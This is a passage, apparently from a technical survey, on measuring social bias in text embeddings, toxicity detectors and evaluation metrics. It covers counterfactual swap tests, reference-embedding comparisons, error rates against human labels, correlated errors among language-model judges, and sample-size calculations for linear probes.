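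These mistakes can also look like a difference between groups. Welbl and colleagues gave each model the start of a tweet and had it write 25 continuations. For the strictly filtered model, Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5 for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for the two dialects, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04. The human study used only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect, so it may have missed a small real difference.

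Using the same detector to filter the training text and evaluate the finished model can hide the detector's errors. If the detector wrongly removes harmless pages about gay people, the model learns less about gay people, and the detector's scores won't reflect this. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made the model worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about women and ethnic minorities and text in African-American English. Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models.

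Scores from different years may not be comparable, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a reanalysis of RealToxicityPrompts, a popular set of text openings for testing language models, in which a later version of Perspective labelled 49% fewer of the same openings toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in another benchmark.

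Finding bias in training data may also improve the finished model less than expected. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) used language models to help detect and remove stereotypes in a collection of text and to balance how often it mentioned different groups. Their checks indicated that the text improved, but models fine-tuned on it did not consistently score better on bias tests. The team attributes this partly to weaknesses in how researchers evaluate bias.

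### Similarity scores as yardsticks

Developers often judge a translation or summary by comparing it with one that a person wrote. Older methods such as BLEU count shared words and phrases. BERTScore and similar methods compare embeddings, so they also match synonyms, but they can give a higher score to a text that fits a stereotype.

*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests five newer methods based on language models and five older ones for bias related to race, gender, religion, physical appearance, age and socioeconomic status. In one example, the reference text is "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". Two candidate texts replace the second "the clerk" with "she" or "he". Nothing indicates the clerk's gender, so both candidates should get the same score, but BERTScore gave the version with "she" 70 and the version with "he" 39 on a scale from 0 to 100.

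The preference reversed for jobs that people associate with men. When the reference text said that a manager was more senior than an attendant, BERTScore scored the version that called the manager "he" at 71 and the version with "she" at 44. MoverScore, a related method that matches each word in one text with similar words in the other, shows how this can happen. In a sentence about a nurse, it matched "she" with "nurse" but "he" with "the".

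Across 396 pairs of sentences about gender, the newer methods' scores differed by an average of 7 to 21 points within each pair, compared with less than 1.3 points for the older methods. The newer methods were also generally more biased on the other five characteristics.

The averages are an imperfect measure of bias. They ignore the direction of each difference, so a method that reacted to pronouns at random would also appear biased, although the examples show differences in the stereotypical direction. The scale also runs from each method's lowest score on the test to its highest, which can make small differences look large. The older methods have an advantage in the gender test because the reference repeats the job title instead of using a pronoun, so "she" and "he" usually both count as mismatches.

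A biased evaluation metric can still influence which systems developers choose. If two translation programs are equally accurate but one always makes nurses female, BERTScore may rank that one higher. Replacing the metric's underlying language model with a debiased one reduced the bias, but the type of scoring method mattered more than the choice of language model. BLEURT, which developers had trained further to predict human ratings, was the most biased of the newer methods, possibly because it also learned the biases in those ratings.

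## How to separate the text's bias from the embedding's

To find out how much the texts and the embedding each contribute to a bias score, a researcher can change one and keep the other fixed, or compare the scores with judgements from another source. Each check misses some problems that another can catch.

### Swapping the group and scoring again

"Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are equally harmless, so if a detector scores them differently, the difference comes from the detector. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned this idea into a measure. They trained a neural network on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. It scored the first sentence 0.98 and the second 0.02. With "Muslim" the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Christian" 0.04. The measure is:

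gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped versions x′

Here f(x) is the classifier's score for a text x. The score for the sentence about gay people differs from the scores for the other four by 0.96, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.94, so its gap, the average of these differences, is 0.78. For short, harmless comments from an internet forum, with 35 identity terms, the average gap was 0.14.

A gap shows that the classifier reacts to the group, but not whether it learned this from a pre-trained embedding or from its labels. A developer can separate the two by training the same classifier on the same labels without the embedding, as Packer and colleagues did with film reviews.

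Some swaps change the meaning of a text. A detector should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first uses the group's name as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They focus on harmless comments, where they expect fewer of these pairs, since a toxic comment is often toxic only because of the group it names. Harmless comments can still produce asymmetric pairs, as when a swap turns "black power" into "white power".

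The test also needs adjusting for measures of gender association, since their scores should change when "he" becomes "she". Sentences that state no gender, such as "The nurse finished the night shift", work better for these measures because any gender lean in the score then comes from the encoder.

A tester should also make swaps that ought not to matter, such as replacing one English female name with another, because any name change can alter a similarity score. A shift in score after swapping names across groups is evidence of group bias only if it is larger or more consistent than the shifts from swaps within a group.

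A classifier can pass the swap test and still have different error rates for different groups. Garg and colleagues trained a version of their classifier to give swapped comments the same score, which cut the average gap between scores from 0.14 to 0.002. The difference between groups in the share of harmless comments it passed also fell, from 0.084 to 0.041, but the difference in the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 0.082 to 0.112. Among test comments that named a group, the new version missed 83 toxic ones that the original had classified correctly. The researchers judged that the swap changed the meaning of 27 of these. The new version's vectors for the identity terms were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the original. This made it harder for the classifier to recognise attacks that depended on which group was named.

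A tester should also swap in words that the developer didn't use, because a fix may not carry over to them. Another version of the classifier replaced 35 known identity terms with a single placeholder, which by design reduced the gap for those terms to zero. For terms outside the list, the gap was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091.

Swapping one group for another can also hide a bias against every group. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) found that replacing one religious term with another changed Perspective's toxicity scores little on average, while freer rewrites by a language model changed them more. One explanation it offers is that Perspective scores every mention of religion as similarly toxic. Comparing each text with a version that names no group would help reveal such a bias.

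### Comparing with a reference embedding

A researcher can also keep the texts fixed and change the encoder. If two encoders give the same texts different gender scores, the difference comes from the encoders. Equal scores are weaker evidence that the bias is in the texts, because both encoders may have learned the same stereotypes from similar web pages.

Someone studying an archive can train one embedding on the archive and another on a reference collection, using identical settings. Subtracting one embedding's bias score from the other's then cancels any distortion that affects both equally, but not distortions that depend on the text, such as the effect of name frequency.

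Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues designed a more elaborate comparison in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. It compares a language model's internal vectors before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can rearrange all of a model's vectors, so a sentence's old and new vectors aren't directly comparable. The researchers therefore have both models encode the same 1,000 neutral sentences, called anchors. They then replace each sentence's vector, e(x), with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

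r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), cos(e(x), e(a₂)), …, cos(e(x), e(a₁₀₀₀)))

Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model has two anchors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sentence at (0.6, 0.8). The sentence's similarities to the anchors are 0.6 and 0.8. If fine-tuning rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the sentence becomes (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the sentence's old and new vectors is 0, as if its meaning had changed completely, but its similarities to the anchors are still 0.6 and 0.8.

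The researchers measure distances between these lists. A group's score, B, is the average distance from sentences about the group to negative statements about a person, minus the average distance to positive ones. The result of the comparison is:

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the original model

If B falls from 0.2 to −0.1, ΔB is −0.3, so the group has moved towards the negative statements. If B is −0.3 in both models, ΔB is 0 even though the group is closer to the negative statements in both. The method therefore measures a change in bias and can't show that either model is unbiased.

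To test it, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and on harmful examples, then blended the results into seven versions of each model, ranging from safe to harmful. They compared ΔB with the change in bias in the models' generated text. The two were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and type of fine-tuning. The strongest correlation was −0.84, and the weakest, for Gemma, was −0.04. The method took about three minutes per model, while tests of generated text took 9 to 156 minutes.

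This is encouraging, but the researchers made some of the models harmful on purpose, and two ordinary embeddings may differ much less. The correlations also combine all the groups and versions, so they may mostly show that ΔB separates harmful versions from safe ones, not that it identifies which group a model treats worst.

Comparing embeddings is also informative only if the bias measure stays the same. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) built two measures from the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. One compares the probability a model assigns to a stereotype when the sentence names a minority group with the probability when it names a majority group. The other tests whether a model infers the stereotype from a person's identity, such as inferring "Sarah lacks moral fiber" from "Sarah is pansexual". Both use a scale on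 which 50 means no bias.

Debiasing one large version of BERT with news articles lowered its score on the first measure from 70.7 to 58.5 but raised its score on the second from 63.2 to 79.5. Felkner and colleagues calculated the second measure in eight ways and found that, across 18 versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the first measure explained at most 33% of the variation in any of the eight. If a researcher changes both the embedding and the measure, a different score could come from either.

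### Checking errors against people's labels

Researchers can use human labels to estimate how often a detector is wrong about each group. They take a random sample of texts about each group, have people label the texts without seeing the detector's decisions, and calculate the detector's false positive and miss rates for each group. The sample has to include texts the detector didn't flag, because those include the misses.

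The error rates can also correct a count. If the detector catches a share t of the prejudiced texts about a group and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, and flags a share q of all of them, the actual share that are prejudiced is:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the earlier example of unequal errors, the detector flagged 5.9% of comments about the first group and 13.5% of those about the second. The formula gives (0.059 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 5% for the first group and (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5% for the second.

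Small errors in the rates can change the corrected result substantially. If the researcher estimated the second group's false positive rate as 12% instead of 10%, the result would be 2.2% instead of 5%. An error of that size would be common with a sample of 200 harmless comments.

Checking a detector for bias requires comparing both its false positive rates and its miss rates across groups. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had a disparity between groups of only 0.046 in false positive rates but 0.510 in miss rates. Someone who checked only the false positives would have concluded that it treated the groups almost equally.

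Equal error rates don't guarantee a good result on the swap test. Suppose every comment that names one group is about sport and every comment that names another is about religion. A detector could classify them all correctly and still give the wrong score to a comment about sport that names the second group. Garg and colleagues therefore treat the two tests as complementary.

An "error" in this check is a disagreement with the labellers, so the error rates depend on who the labellers were and what they were told, as the earlier example of tweets in African-American English showed. If the labellers share a stereotype with the embedding, they may accept the same polite insults that the detector passes, and those insults will not be counted as errors.

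The definition of hate speech also matters. HateCheck, the set of tests that Wang and Song used, counts only attacks on protected groups as hate speech. All four chat models they tested wrongly flagged sentences such as "You are human garbage", which is abusive but names no group. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition to the instructions, Hy4 missed 13 sentences about immigrants that it had previously caught, because the definition doesn't list immigrants. HateCheck nevertheless labels those sentences as hateful.

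A researcher should report who labelled the texts and which definition they used. Keeping each person's labels, and not only the majority decision, lets the researcher recalculate the error rates using labels from members of the group concerned, who may be better at recognising a reclaimed slur or a coded insult.

### Asking a language model instead

Human labels are slow and expensive, so many researchers now ask a large language model whether a text is prejudiced. If the model's mistakes are independent of the embedding's, a text that both flag is much more likely to be prejudiced.

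Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are prejudiced, and that an embedding-based detector and a language model each catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent within each group, both will flag about 32 prejudiced comments and 9.5 harmless ones, so 77% of their shared flags are correct. If they always make the same decisions, both will flag 40 prejudiced comments and 95 harmless ones, so only 30% of their shared flags are correct, the same as for either one alone.

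No study seems to have directly measured whether a language model's mistakes are independent of an embedding's on the same texts. Indirect evidence suggests they aren't. Language models and embeddings both learn from which words people use together. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many models designed to avoid open bias still show implicit bias in tests modelled on human psychology, and it connects such biases with the same word statistics that shape embeddings.

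*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) introduced one of these tests, which prompts a model to associate words with social groups. According to *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025), the test's results correlate strongly with embedding-based measures of bias. This suggests that the two kinds of system contain similar associations, but it doesn't show that they misjudge the same comments. The gap in detecting hate against women is a more direct hint of shared errors, since it appeared in both BERT classifiers and two of Wang and Song's chat models.

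Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

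The same pattern appears in judgements about prejudice. Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, found that models from the same family tended to judge social biases more consistently with one another. In Wang and Song's study, all four models were wrong about the same 26 sentences, compared with about 2.7 expected if their errors were independent. Most of those 26 errors came from the mismatch over the definition of hate speech, so they are evidence that the models share an idea of hate more than that they share a prejudice. Even so, asking several language models is much less informative than asking the same number of independent judges.

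*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found that surface noise in a text makes language models more likely to call it biased. Combining several kinds of noise, as real users' writing does, made the effect up to 2.5 times as large as that of any single kind. Some models were much more robust than others. A model could therefore rate one community's posts as more prejudiced than another's because their spelling is messier.

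In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and made the opposite mistake 270 times. Its F1 score was 0.865, almost the same as the 0.864 of TweetHate, an existing detector, but TweetHate had higher precision.

Language models have even more trouble judging whether another classifier's decision was biased. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found this approach less reliable than calculating how much each word contributed to a hate-speech classifier's decision. Qwen3-4B, a small model, labeled only 86 of 4,000 decisions as biased. A larger model did better when asked directly.

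A language model is more useful for choosing which texts people should label than for replacing the people. If the model and the embedding-based detector disagree about a text, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can decide which. The researcher should also have people label some texts on which the two agree, because mistakes that both make will be among those.

### When finding no bias means something

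A probe may fail to detect a group just because the test was too small. Hai and Li worked out how large the test needs to be. The formula given earlier assumes that the probe never confuses two texts that mention their groups, but their full version drops this assumption.

A text is marked if it mentions a group, and α is the share of texts that are marked. The vectors of marked texts form two clusters, one for each group, whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The vectors of unmarked texts form a third cluster halfway between them. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

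Of two random texts, one from each group, both are marked with probability α². Their scores then differ by s on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, so the best possible probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one is marked with probability 2α(1 − α). The average difference is then only s/2, because the unmarked cluster is halfway between the others, so the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)). Neither is marked with probability (1 − α)², and the probe can only guess. Adding the three cases gives:

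best AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

For s = 8, Φ(s/√2) is almost exactly 1 and Φ(s/(2√2)) is 0.998. With the same embedding, the best AUC is 1.00 if every text is marked, 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.245 = 0.75 if 30% are marked, and 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.998 + 0.405 = 0.59 if 10% are marked.

The next step is to work out how many texts it takes to distinguish such an AUC from chance. If the probe's scores are unrelated to the groups, the AUC averages 0.5. For n₁ test texts from one group and n₂ from the other, its standard deviation is:

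σ₀ = √((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂))

With n texts split equally between the groups, this is about 1/√(3n). For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal, the best AUC has to exceed 0.5 by about 2.49 standard deviations. Rearranging gives the number of test texts:

n ≈ 2.49² / (3 × (best AUC − 0.5)²)

The table applies these formulas to two levels of separation. The smallest sample sizes are rough because the calculation uses a normal approximation.

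| Share of texts marked | Best AUC, s = 8 | Test texts needed, s = 8 | Best AUC, s = 1 | Test texts needed, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 9 | 0.76 | 31 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 32 | 0.58 | 310 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 230 | 0.53 | 2,700 |
| 3% | 0.53 | 2,400 | 0.51 | 30,000 |

An audit of 100 texts, 10% of them marked, would therefore often find nothing even at s = 8.

Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the smallest share of marked texts that a test can detect. With the same error rates, it is 2.05 × 2.49 / (s√n), which works only when s is small. For s = 8 and 300 texts, it gives 3.7%, while the full formula gives 8.7%. The shortcut's result keeps falling as s grows, but a probe can't learn anything about two unmarked texts, however far apart the marked clusters are. Hai and Li note that for large s, the threshold no longer depends on s and is approximately 2.49σ₀, or 8.3% for 300 texts.

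Their tests on six language models covered gender, race, religion and age. When all the sentences were marked, every model had an AUC of about 1.0, but s ranged from 8 to 40, so a perfect AUC doesn't show which model separates groups most strongly. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum of about 0.75. Across nine different shares of marked sentences, the formula's AUC predictions were typically off by 0.015.

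The sample sizes in the table are minimums for a probe that already uses the best direction. In practice, a researcher has to estimate that direction from separate training texts. In tests on artificial data, probes trained this way needed 2 to 2.5 times the predicted share of marked texts. If the researcher uses cross-validation, in which texts alternate between training and test data, Hai and Li recommend multiplying σ₀ by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of texts.

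Natural wording also weakens the signal. When a chatbot paraphrased the template sentences, s for gender in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 8.3 to 2.8. A more powerful classifier is unlikely to help, because under the theory's assumptions the formula's limit applies to every classifier. In 72 comparisons on the language models, a small neural network's AUC was typically 0.015 lower than the linear probe's.

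To use the theory, an auditor first counts the marked texts and chooses the smallest s that would matter. If there are too few marked texts to detect a signal that small, the auditor should add more or report the test as underpowered. If there are enough and the probe detects no signal, the auditor can report that a linear signal of that size is unlikely at that share of marked texts. That result is far more informative than a low SEAT score, which can't show that bias is absent.

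A positive result shows only that the vectors encode the group, which isn't in itself prejudice. To find a stereotype, the auditor also has to test whether the vectors link a group to something that the text doesn't link it to.

Hai and Li tested embedding models on 160 gender-neutral sentences about 16 professions, such as "The person works as a nurse". A probe trained only on sentences that state a gender separated stereotypically male jobs from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. The models' vectors therefore connect these jobs with gender even when the sentence doesn't, although 16 professions are a small sample.

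The theory assumes that unmarked texts reveal nothing about the group, which limits where it applies. When the researchers gave most of the unmarked sentences labels that matched the stereotype, the AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 even with very few marked sentences, instead of falling towards 0.5. In ordinary text, where nurses are more often women, an auditor who counts only explicit mentions of gender will underestimate how much the embedding can reveal.
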